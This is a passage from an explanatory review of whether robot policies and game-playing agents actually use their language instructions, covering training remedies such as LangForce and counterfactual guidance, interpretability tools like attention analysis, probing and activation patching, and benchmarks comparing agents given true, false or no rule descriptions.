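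Images alone were far less useful in unfamiliar surroundings. Lian and colleagues also trained models on recordings of real robots and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the recordings. The model without instructions fitted its training data reasonably well but had a success rate near zero in the simulation, while the version with instructions averaged 55.2%.

LangForce trains the full policy and the vision-only prior together. It adds 64 learned tokens, called action queries, which collect the information that the network uses to choose a movement. Each token can use only the input that comes before it. For the vision-only prior, the queries come after the picture but before the instruction, so they can't use the instruction. For the full policy, they come after both. The network learns to predict the demonstrated movements in both cases, but after training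 the robot runs only the full policy.

A third part of the training objective rewards the network when the queries in the first branch make the instruction easier to predict:

log p(l|o, H) − log p(l|o)

H is the network's internal representation of those queries. Training holds the second term fixed, because the network could otherwise increase the difference just by getting worse at predicting the instruction from the picture. Lian and colleagues intend this reward to make the representation of an action carry information that the picture lacks about the instruction.

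It isn't clear that the reward can work for this reason, because the queries in the first branch receive only the picture and so can't contain any information about the instruction that isn't already in the picture. The reward may help in another way, for example by preserving the pretrained model's knowledge of language. Lian and colleagues found that their ordinary robot policy produced gibberish when given a mathematical question, while the LangForce version could still answer.

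Whatever the reason, LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. Adding only the queries reached 57.5% in SimplerEnv, so most of the gain there came from the training objective. In a test where a real robot arm had learned to pick up each of four vegetables in the same scene, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts and the ordinary model in 71.

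### Amplifying the instruction

Fang and colleagues use a similar decomposition after training. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, predicts one movement with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Suppose the robot would move its gripper 10 cm to the left, towards the familiar object, if it had no instruction, but only 6 cm to the left if it had one. The instruction shifts the movement 4 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the shift becomes 6 cm, so the gripper moves 4 cm to the left. With ω = 3, the shift becomes 12 cm, so the gripper moves 2 cm to the right.

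On LIBERO-CF, this raised π0.5's success rate on new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% when a separate model trained without text made the second prediction. The share of episodes in which π0.5 did the old task fell much more, from 60.9% to 36.2%, so the method often stopped the robot from doing the old task without getting it to complete the new one. It helped OpenVLA-OFT very little, raising its success rate from 0.4% to 2.1%, presumably because the instruction had hardly any effect on that policy to amplify.

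A more obvious remedy is to change the training data so that the robot can't infer the task from the picture alone. Fang and colleagues tried this with a real robot that had seen 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene. It completed 3 of 40 attempts at alternative tasks when it had seen no demonstrations of them. With two demonstrations of each, it completed 22, and with guidance as well, 30. The added demonstrations also taught the robot how to do those tasks, so the improvement doesn't come only from following language better. But two demonstrations are very few, and Lian and colleagues also regard collecting data in ambiguous scenes as the more fundamental long-term solution.

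Blanking out instructions at random during training, a technique often used for image generators, had the opposite effect. When Fang and colleagues tried it on π0.5, the share of episodes in which the robot touched the named object on the Spatial tasks fell from 39.3% to 9.5%. Training the policy to act without instructions apparently made it more likely to ignore them.

### Remedies in unfamiliar scenes

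Of the two methods based on the decomposition, LangForce has the better evidence in unfamiliar scenes, because Lian and colleagues tested it in SimplerEnv, which looks different from the training recordings. However, they measured how often the robot completed its task and didn't swap the instructions, so better general vision could also explain the higher score. With unfamiliar objects on LIBERO-CF, guidance raised π0.5's success rate from 6.9% to 10.3%, but Fang and colleagues tested it in layouts based on the training scenes.

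Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 recordings with varied lighting, backgrounds, camera positions and wording. Its success rate on their altered versions of LIBERO rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, with by far the largest gain under new camera angles. A robot can handle a new camera angle without paying more attention to its instructions, so most of the overall improvement probably has little to do with language.

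Lin and colleagues first trained their policy on 33,000 short movements paired with descriptions but no images, so that it had to learn which words went with which movement. When they combined this with ordinary robot data, the policy's success rate on real tasks was 83.3%, 45 percentage points higher than that of a policy with no such pretraining, and it coped better with visual changes. That gain includes the benefit of ordinary pretraining, although the image-free data on its own also helped more than ordinary data did. Repeating the test with conflicting pictures on the improved policy would show more directly whether it follows the words better.

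## Evidence from inside the network

If a robot moves differently when its instruction changes, the text affects its behaviour, but the robot may be responding to the noun, the verb, or only the unfamiliar wording. To find out which words matter and where they enter the computation, researchers can record the network's activations or change some of them while it runs.

### Which sentence gets the attention

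Attention weights are the easiest of the network's internal numbers to inspect, because they show how much each word or sentence contributes to a summary that the rest of the network uses. Zhong and colleagues plotted them for txt2π on the full version of Read to Fight Monsters. The attention guided by the goal consistently fell on the clause naming the team to defeat. In later layers, attention fell mostly near modifiers and monsters, especially those on the grid. This sequence roughly matches the order in which the agent needs the information.

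However, txt2π could find the team's clause just by matching words. The goal and the document both contain a name such as "Order of the Forest", and txt2π processes them with the same LSTM weights, so the name probably produces similar vectors in both places even before training.

EMMA had no such help in Messenger. Hanjie and colleagues gave it twelve descriptions, one for each entity, and measured how much weight it put on each description for each symbol. For every symbol, it put the most weight on the matching description. Six of the entities came in two groups of three (dog, bird and fish; mage, sword and orb), and in training each appeared only with the other two in its group. Counting words could therefore only narrow "dog" down to three symbols. An agent that then guessed, giving each name in a group a different symbol, would match all six correctly only one time in 36. EMMA's map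 is stronger evidence of grounding than txt2π's because EMMA must have learned these links from the rewards its actions earned.

The map shows only that EMMA found the dog's sentence. The evidence that it also understood "enemy" or "goal" comes from its success in unseen games.

### Does attention explain the output?

A word can receive a high attention weight without having much effect on the output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is removed or its input changes slightly. They studied networks that classify texts or answer questions about them, and used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and sensitivity to small changes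 averaged about 0.37 for a bidirectional LSTM and about 0.65 for a simpler network that processed each word separately.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights by hand and left the rest of the network alone. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but very different weights, which emphasised "was", gave practically the same prediction. The prediction therefore didn't depend on the original weights, even though a plot of them makes it look as if "waste" decided it.

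Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained network had produced the altered weights, and that attention can be one explanation of an output without being the only one. For a fairer comparison, they trained whole networks to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. The networks managed this, though their weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights also did much better on two of the other three datasets, so they evidently contained information about which words mattered. Even so, Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their alternatives should worry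 anyone who treats attention as the only true explanation of a decision.

They also recommend checking whether a network needs attention at all, by making all the attention weights equal. On two sets of news articles, this barely reduced accuracy. Rougher tests suggest that the agents that read manuals do need attention. txt2π did much worse without one of its two kinds of attention to the document. Hanjie and colleagues' agent that averaged the sentences won only 6.7% of unseen stage 1 games, although it also differed from EMMA in other ways.

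Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM caused much of the problem, because it mixes information from surrounding words into each word's vector. txt2π's LSTM runs through the whole document, so a high weight on the clause about the Order of the Forest could bring in information from a neighbouring clause. EMMA processes each sentence separately, and its later layers learn about an entity only through the weighted mixture of sentences. The objection is therefore much weaker when EMMA's map is used to show which sentence it relied on. Finding the important words within a sentence is harder, because BERT mixes information between them too. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends saliency methods for this, because they are designed to measure how much each input word affects the output.

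### Information that the network holds but doesn't use

Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations (the numbers its layers produce). *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes on an agent that plays Sokoban to predict where the agent would later move and which way it would push the boxes. This agent received no text, but researchers could use a similar probe to look for "the mage is fleeing" in an agent that reads a manual.

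A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but the network may not use it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) identified the type of prompt from the late layers of five robot policies with over 99% accuracy, even though the prompt often had little effect on what the robots did. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes.

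*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found a similar gap in language models trained by reinforcement learning on a game between X and O. The models' activations encoded whose turn it was, but pushing them towards the other player's turn never made a model choose that player's move, at any layer or strength. Very large random changes to the activations did disrupt the output, so the intervention method could affect the computation.

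### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that would work like this in the tile room:

1. Choose two texts that differ in one respect, such as "blue tiles are traps" (true) and "green tiles are traps" (false).
2. Run the network on the true text and save its activations.
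3. Run it on the false text with the same picture, but overwrite the activations at one layer with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the action moves back towards what it was with the true text.
5. Repeat for other layers and other words.

If M is some measure of the output, the effect of patching layer ℓ is

effect(ℓ) = M(false text, with layer ℓ from the true run) − M(false text)

Suppose M is the probability that the agent crosses the green tile, and M is 0.95 with the true text and 0.05 with the false one. If patching a layer raises M from 0.05 to 0.65, the effect is 0.6, or two thirds of the 0.9 gap.

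Copying activations from the true run into the false run tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on the activations that were replaced. The two tests can give different answers. If the behaviour requires two components together, restoring only one does nothing. If a component has a backup, breaking it may have little effect. The choice of texts also limits what patching can find. Both sentences above contain "traps", so patching between them can find where the network handles the colour but not where it handles the word "traps".

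Grant and colleagues recorded a robot policy's activations throughout one task and inserted them while the policy faced a different scene and instruction. The policy π0.5 followed the recorded task's path 99.6% of the time. In all 50 trials on a real arm, it went to the object's recorded position even though they had moved the object 10–15 cm away. They conclude that the policy replays movements tied to fixed coordinates. But they inserted the activations at layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action module, which are the last two layers if the numbering starts at 0. Little computation remains after that point, so inserting the activations may mostly have copied a finished movement.

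Another of their experiments is better evidence about text. They edited activations at the positions of the instruction's words, in the part of the network that processes vision and language. When the robot had no instruction, these edits restored its choice of goal in four of five policies, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. These positions evidently carry enough information to select a task, but that would be true whether the policy interprets the instruction or uses it as a label.

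### Five ways to corrupt an instruction

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used patching to see how different kinds of words affect movement. They studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, in which a separate "action expert" generates the movements. They sampled 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of the ten tasks in LIBERO's Long suite and corrupted the instructions in five ways:

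| Corruption | Example | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "mug" becomes "cup" | Weak response | Weak response |
| More general term | "stove" becomes "kitchen appliance" | Weak | Weak |
| Reversed direction | "left plate" becomes "right plate" | Strong, especially in early layers | Strongest of all in early layers |
| Absent object | "mug" becomes "trombone" | Weaker than for a changed verb | About the same as for a synonym |
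| No instruction | Blank | Strong | Strong, and strongest of all in late layers |

The action expert starts with random noise x₀ and gradually turns it into a movement x₁. At each stage it predicts the overall change, x₁ − x₀. Wulff and Cangelosi measured the squared error of this prediction, using the demonstrated movement as the correct x₁.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every layer, so they began with a cheaper approximation called attribution patching:

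effect(ℓ) ≈ (a_true − a_corrupted) · ∇M

Here a_true and a_corrupted are the layer's activations in the two runs, and ∇M is the sensitivity of the error to small changes in the activations. The researchers then checked some of the layers with activation patching.

For GR00T N1.7, the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.95. Most of the instruction's influence appeared in layers 0 to 10 of 32, and reversed directions had their largest effects at layers 3, 5 and 7. The effects rose and fell in a regular pattern that matched the design of the action expert, which takes in language only at every fourth layer.

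For π0.5, attribution patching pointed to the earliest layers, the area around layer 6, and the layers after 12, and it showed the largest effect of reversed directions at layer 1. But its results had a correlation of only 0.09 with those from activation patching. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, attribution patching estimated the effect of reversed directions at 0.0002 to 0.0013, while activation patching gave roughly −0.05 to −0.35. By the paper's formula, a negative value means that restoring the true text reduced the error, as one would expect if the direction mattered. Elsewhere in the paper, negative values are interpreted the opposite way, so the sizes are more reliable than the signs. Activation patching did confirm that π0.5 responds strongly in its early layers.

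The comparison between kinds of words is also rough. Only some instructions contain a direction that can be reversed, so the large effects of direction words come from fewer tasks than the effects of other words. And because the demonstration used the left-hand plate, the error would rise whether the robot correctly went to the right-hand plate or was merely confused. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore claim that language influences the action, but leave open whether the models interpret it correctly.

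They also measured how much each corruption changed the overall pattern of similarities among the network's representations. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction changed this pattern very little, although it changed the movement a lot. They suggest that "left" and "right" have very similar vectors because people use them in similar contexts. A small change inside a network can evidently have a large effect on its output if later layers are sensitive to it.

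### When the named object isn't there

The weak response to "trombone" could mean either that the policy is robust to wrong words or that it ignores nouns altogether. A robust policy might respond weakly because there is no trombone to fetch, and a person who heard the wrong word might also guess the intended object from the scene.

Naming an absent object had almost the same effect on GR00T N1.7 as using a synonym. If the model had been relying on the noun's meaning, "trombone" should have disturbed its movement more than "cup" did. Its tolerance of synonyms is therefore poor evidence that it understands them. The picture probably made the noun unnecessary in many of these tasks. In tests by Grant and colleagues, π0.5 still completed 57% of the Long tasks without any instruction, and an earlier version of GR00T completed 67%.

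The strong response to reversed directions suggests that the models may use words mainly to choose between things they can see. "Left plate" and "right plate" can both refer to something on the table, but "trombone" can't, so even a policy that uses nouns would have to rely on the picture. An experimenter could test this by putting soup and tomato sauce on the table and changing "soup" to "sauce" in the instruction. If the arm goes to the sauce, the weak response to "trombone" looks like a sensible fallback. If the arm still goes to the soup, the policy probably isn't using the noun.

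### A patching test for rule words

Two searches of the preprint literature found no study that probed or patched an agent given rule descriptions. The world models trained on Messenger would be a good place to start such experiments. Zhang and colleagues' model outputs the row and column of each entity, so an experimenter can see directly where it predicts the mage will go.

Suppose the mage starts four squares to the agent's right, and two manuals differ only in that the first describes the mage as chasing the agent and the second describes it as fleeing. The experimenter runs the model on the first manual, saves the vector it extracts from the mage's sentence, and inserts this vector into a run on the second manual. If the model now predicts that the mage will step left, toward the agent, the vector controls the predicted movement.

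So far, this adds little to what one could learn by swapping the sentences. A more revealing version takes the movement from a sentence about something else:

v_new = v(mage flees) + v(ferry chases) − v(ferry flees)

Here v is the vector extracted from a sentence, and all the sentences give the same role. If the model predicts that the mage will chase the agent, it represents movement in a form that it can apply to different entities. We would not expect this prediction from a network that used each whole sentence as a label. The test would be most convincing with an entity that had never chased the agent in training.

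Nguyen and Lee's agent, LED-WM, is better suited to testing actions because its policy acts on the world model's internal state, so a single patch could change both the prediction and the action. For example, if the mage is an enemy near the direct route to the message, the agent can go straight past a fleeing mage but should detour around a chasing one. LED-WM doesn't reconstruct the grid, so the experimenter would need a probe to read the predicted movement. LED-WM also uses movement words to match sentences to entities, and a patch could disturb that matching. Patching only the value vectors, which carry a sentence's content after matching, would avoid this problem.

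If the prediction changed but the action didn't, the policy would not be using something the world model had learned from the text. If only the action changed, the agent might have linked the phrase directly to a response without learning how the mage moves. If neither changed, the network might still be using the word "chasing" through a pathway that wasn't patched, so the experimenter would have to patch several places at once before concluding that it doesn't use the word. As controls, the experimenter could insert random vectors of the same size, which should have no consistent effect, and patch the ferry's sentence, which should change the ferry's predicted movement but not the mage's.

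## Rules learned by acting or known in advance

A network that represents "the mage is chasing" may not have got this information from the text. It could have inferred it from the mage's movements over a few steps. If the agent contains a pretrained language model, the rule might also have come from pretraining. Both possibilities are harder to exclude in newer agents, which tend to have more memory and more prior knowledge.

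### Training an agent to find the rule

An agent with a memory can learn a rule while it plays, without changing its network's weights. Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained a recurrent network to do this in *RL²* (2016). At each step, the network receives its last action and the reward that followed, along with the usual observation. It keeps its memory across several consecutive attempts under the same rules, then starts with an empty memory when the rules change. Training maximises the total reward over each series of attempts.

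Suppose the tile room has two colours, one of which is a fatal trap, and the agent gets no text and six attempts per series. It has to guess on the first attempt. Whether or not it survives, it then knows which colour is the trap and can cross safely in the other five. Its average success rate is 5.5/6, or about 0.92, compared with 0.5 for an agent that forgets the first result. Training therefore strongly favours remembering. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this as two speeds of learning. The weights change slowly and store general knowledge about the whole family of tasks, while the memory changes quickly and adapts to the current task.

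Duan and colleagues tested their network on a slot machine with several arms, each paying out with a fixed but unknown probability. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 49.9 for random pulls and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The same network caught up when it was trained to copy the Gittins index, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning, not a lack of memory. None of these networks received any text, so an agent can evidently become very good at discovering its situation without reading.

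### AdA and its hidden rules

DeepMind applied this approach on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which presents AdA, an agent that views a simulated 3D world through a first-person camera. The world has "production rules", which remove some objects and create others when a condition holds. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, they might disappear and leave a purple cube. AdA receives the rules as numerical codes, but the designers can hide a whole rule, one of its objects, or the relation that triggers it. Some rules are dead ends that use up objects the agent needs, so trying everything can make the task impossible. The world resets after each attempt of 10 to 40 seconds, but AdA keeps its memory.

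In one task, AdA has to hold a black cube, but the room doesn't contain one. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects that AdA needs. When AdA has only one or two attempts, it tries out combinations and either makes the cube or destroys the objects it needs. When it has eight attempts, it scores almost as well on the last one as an agent that had trained further on the test tasks.

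In over 80% of 1,000 new tasks, AdA did better on its last attempt when it was given more attempts. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as 100 human players, who had first practised on 23 other tasks. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

The paper contrasts AdA, which finds the rules by experiment, with the agents in Read to Fight Monsters, which learn them from text. The contrast is only partial, because AdA sometimes sees the rules too. The 1,000 test tasks hide parts of the rules at random, so the overall scores mix tasks where AdA could read a rule with tasks where it had to discover it. Running each task once with all its rules visible and once with all of them hidden would separate the two.

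### Separating inference from reading

An agent that picks the safe tile on its first step in nearly every room can't have learned the colour by acting, because it has had no feedback yet. Feedback includes more than reward, though. In Messenger, an agent that waits a few steps can see which entity is chasing it, which is information the manual also contains.

A game in which the first mistake is fatal, such as Read to Fight Monsters, also makes it harder for an agent to learn the rules by acting. But this works only if the rules change after every game or the agent's memory doesn't carry over. Otherwise, an agent trained like RL² could lose the first game, learn from it, and win the next five under the same rules.

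When the rules stay the same, the experimenter can plot the score by attempt, with and without text. In the series of six attempts described above, an agent that reads and remembers scores 1 every time if it has the text. Without the text, it averages 0.5 on the first attempt and 1 after that. The text therefore raises the score by 0.5 on the first attempt but not on later ones, so the average gain over the six attempts is only 0.08. Narasimhan and colleagues found the same pattern during training, where descriptions sped up learning without raising the final score.

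Both conditions have to allow the same number of attempts. AdA is given the number it has left, so it may use the first of eight to explore. A low score on that attempt could reflect useful exploration rather than a failure to use the rules.

### A false description, early and late

Changing the text to a false one adds a further test. Suppose the trap in the tile room costs a little reward but doesn't end the episode, and the agent has to cross the tiles many times. The two colours are equally likely to be the trap, and there is no way around them. The table shows what each kind of agent should do on its first crossing and on later ones:

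| Agent | True text, first | True text, later | No text, first | No text, later | False text, first | False text, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads or uses labels, no memory | Right | Right | Guesses | Guesses | Wrong | Wrong |
| Reads or uses labels, and learns by acting | Right | Right | Guesses | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Ignores the text, no memory | Guesses | Guesses | Guesses | Guesses | Guesses | Guesses |
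| Ignores the text, learns by acting | Guesses | Right | Guesses | Right | Guesses | Right |
| Relies on prior knowledge, and the rule is familiar | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |

(The predictions for label use assume that the false sentence occurred in training.)

After the first crossing, an agent that reads the text and learns by acting behaves exactly like one that ignores the text and learns by acting. Only the reading agent's wrong choice on the first crossing shows that it used the false sentence before dropping it.

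How quickly an agent should drop a false description depends on how far it trusts the text and how clear the contrary evidence is. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, use Bayes' rule to combine the two sources:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T)

T is a theory of the game's rules, E is the agent's experience, and L is the text. P(L | T) is the probability that someone who believed T would write L.

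Suppose the text warns about blue tiles, and the agent thinks this warning is 19 times as likely if blue is the trap than if red is. It starts 95% confident that blue is the trap, so it steps on red and loses some reward. If rewards are noisy, and this loss is nine times as likely when red is the trap, its confidence in blue falls to 68%, so it should step on red again. After a second such loss, its confidence falls to 19%, and it should switch to blue. An agent that follows a false text after one bad result may therefore be reasoning correctly. If rewards were not noisy, it should switch after the first loss.

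The kind of falsehood matters too, because a false assurance of safety is a better test than a false warning of whether an agent can abandon a bad description. In one of the games that Colas and colleagues studied, one human player and one run of their computer model received a false warning that green blocks were dangerous. Both avoided green blocks completely for three episodes, while other players touched them about five times on average over the same period. An agent that obeys a false warning may never find out that it is false, whereas an agent that trusts a false assurance runs into the danger and discovers the error much sooner.

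### People with and without manuals

People can read, so their results show roughly what to expect from these designs when reading and learning by acting work together. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited people online who had never played Frostbite, an Atari game with ice floes, birds, fish and an igloo. Before playing, one group read the original manual and answered questions about it, and another watched a video of a fairly good player. A third group played with the objects blurred so that they couldn't recognise the birds and fish.

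| Condition | People | Mean score in first episode | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71 | 356 | 167–545 |
| Blurred objects | 63 | 417 | 216–618 |
| Manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144–2,552 |
| Video | 72 | 1,144 | 683–1,605 |

In their first episode, people who had read the manual scored about five times as much as people with no help, who needed about five minutes of play to reach roughly 1,000 points. Tsividis and colleagues point out that the manual, unlike the video, showed no moves that people could copy, and suggest that readers used it to build a mental model of the game.

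A whole episode is a less strict test of whether players knew the rules in advance than a first move, because someone who survives longer thanks to the manual also has more time to learn by playing. The manual covered the goal of the game as well as the objects, and the questions may have made people concentrate. A group that studied a manual for a different game would have helped to control for this.

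Dubey and colleagues (2018) found that people's prior knowledge of objects helped them in a simple platform game without a manual. When the game's familiar textures were replaced, people took twice as long to finish, while a reinforcement-learning agent did about as well as before. Blurring Frostbite had no significant effect on people's performance, perhaps because its water, ice and igloos were still recognisable.

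Colas and colleagues studied how people combine advice with play, using ten games made of coloured squares that revealed little about what each object did. Of the 120 participants, 40 played without help, 40 received advice from an earlier human player, and 40 received advice from the computer model. With human advice, the median number of attempts people needed fell from 4 to 2.25. In four of the games, people and models that received warnings died 37% to 67% less often. Advice helped most where the rules were obscure and least where the game mainly required fast reactions.

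The computer model improved as well, from a median of 2.5 attempts to 1.25. It keeps 20 candidate sets of rules, written as small programs. It runs each one to see how well the program predicts what has happened, and uses a language model to estimate how likely someone who believed those rules would be to give the advice. The text enters the calculation directly, so this model is certain to use it. A language model playing on its own (Llama 3.1, now an old model) didn't learn significantly better with advice.

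Colas and colleagues left out agents that learn language through reinforcement learning, such as those trained on Read to Fight Monsters. They argue that such agents need thousands of episodes paired with text and can't use a single new message in a player's own words. EMMA handled new combinations of facts in Messenger, but only after long training on similar sentences. The people in Colas and colleagues' study needed only one message per game.

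### Games a language model may already know

A language model can use a new description of the rules without special training, but it may not need the description. In an early example, *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 notes extracted from the paper that introduced Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. The reward is roughly the number of achievements, out of 22.

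| What GPT-4 received | Reward |
|---|---|
| Notes on the full paper | 12.3 |
| The same notes without one requirement | 9.4 |
| Only the list of actions and their requirements | 8.2 |
| No notes | 0.5 |
| Random actions, for comparison | 2.1 |

The gap between 12.3 and 0.5 suggests that GPT-4 used the paper, especially as Wu and colleagues say that Crafter came out after the model's training data ended. But the notes also named the available actions, and the program chose a default action whenever it didn't recognise the model's answer. Without the notes, GPT-4 may have failed partly because its answers didn't use the names the program recognised.

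In the second row, the researchers deleted the fact that making a wooden pickaxe requires a table nearby. The agent tried to make one without a table, failed, and eventually worked out what was missing. It could have learned this by acting, but Minecraft has the same requirement, so GPT-4 may have partly remembered it.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, found that a later version of GPT-4 knew a good deal about Crafter. It answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about the game correctly, and it earned a reward of 7.7 without the rules when the prompt listed the actions and achievements. They then changed the rules. In one altered world, mining stone produces diamonds, and in another, drinking water requires a sapling. The prompt warned the model that some rules differed from Minecraft's. In some runs it also contained the world's true rules or those of the original Crafter,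 which were now partly false:

| World | No rules | True rules | Original rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Crafter | 7.7 | 7.9 | 7.9 (the same rules) |
| Altered survival and crafting | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| Altered crafting only | 5.0 | – | 1.8 |

Giving the model the true rules raised its score by only 0.2 in the original game, where it already knew most of them, but by 3.4 in the altered game. Prior knowledge can't explain the gain in the altered game, because much of that knowledge was wrong there.

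In the world where only crafting had changed, the false rules lowered the reward from 5.0 to 1.8. With nine runs per condition, this drop is well outside the noise, though the drop from 1.5 to 0.8 isn't. The text evidently influenced the agent even when it was harmful. These rewards are totals for whole episodes, so they don't show whether the agent began to distrust the false rules later on.

Agents sometimes followed old habits even when they had the correct information. In one run, another GPT-4 agent inferred that a table required two diamonds, then made a new plan to collect wood for it. Skilled human players reached a reward of 16 to 18 after five episodes in the altered worlds.

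### Current models with and without the rules

Current models do far better when they are given the rules of an unfamiliar game. *Witness* (2026), a benchmark of interactive puzzles with hidden rules, compared two texts for each of eight games. One was a card stating the rules and how to win, and the other was the same length but gave only general advice about experimenting. Both explained the controls, which avoids the problem with the SPRING comparison. The card raised the score of Anthropic's Opus-5 by 34.1 points, from about 64 to 97.8, and the model solved every level in all 40 runs. Longer prompts and better knowledge of the controls are unlikely to explain this gain. Memorised labels are also unlikely to explain it, since the researchers had only just written the cards. A false card in the same format would show how far the model trusts the text over what it sees.

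Even with the card, a second model in the same study had considerable difficulty. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) suggests one reason. It tests agents on long visual puzzles and asks them at intervals to state the rules. A card with the rules raised the share of rules stated correctly from 43% to 88%, but raised the share of levels completed only from 50% to 60%. In 16 sessions, the agent could state every rule by the end, but in 7 of these it left levels unsolved. An agent can therefore take in a description and still fail because it can't plan far enough ahead, so a small gain in score is weak evidence that it didn't read the description.

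The agents in LongPuzzleBench also discovered rules by playing. Without the card, the model Sol stated most of the rules it got right only after it started playing. Comparing such an agent's final scores with and without text understates what it got from the text, as in the tile room with six attempts.

Disguising a well-known game doesn't rule out prior knowledge. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes a version of tic-tac-toe that uses B and W instead of X and O and never names the game. Performance stayed about the same under such disguises, and the models' written reasoning shows that they often recognised the game from its rules. A model has to do some reading to recognise the game, but it may then choose its moves from memory. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the game's rules, not just the names of its parts.

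*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) uses text games whose hidden rules deliberately have no real-world associations. For example, a large creature might require a small weapon. Replacing the names in these games with nonsense syllables made no reliable difference, as expected if ordinary knowledge about weapons and monsters didn't help.

Familiar habits still affect which rules current models follow. In *ICLWorld* (2026), three models that weren't given the rule for a task succeeded in only a few computer tasks and no robot tasks, and each success was a coincidence. For example, one model happened to open the conversation with the most unread messages, as the rule required. When the models were given the rules, they followed some better than others. In the number puzzle 2048, they succeeded far more often when the rule was to maximise the score than when it was to keep the largest tile in a corner. These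 rules are closer to instructions than to descriptions of how the environment works, and keeping a tile in a corner may simply be harder. The models also had to label problems by difficulty, and they followed rules based on the number of examples on the screen more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even. Checking whether a number is odd is easy, so habit is the likelier explanation there.

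Prior knowledge can also interfere with learning by acting. *SciGame* (2026) tests whether models can discover scientific laws, some real and some altered, from a few observations. With four observations, nine models averaged 58.6% on its historical tasks when the laws were real, and none succeeded when the laws were altered. On its temporal tasks, the average fell from 21.3% with real laws to 8.9% with altered ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 16.7% on the altered temporal tasks when it could interact adaptively, up from 9.7% with a fixed set of observations.

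The models may have recognised the real laws instead of discovering them, in which case the 58.6% overstates how well they learn from evidence. The altered laws may also be harder to infer from four observations, regardless of what a model already knows. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) addresses a related problem by using invented games, including one where stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted. Ten of its games are identical in every episode, so an agent could improve just by repeating the moves that worked. The other ten change the visible situation between episodes but keep the underlying rule, so an agent that improves there has probably learned something about the rule.
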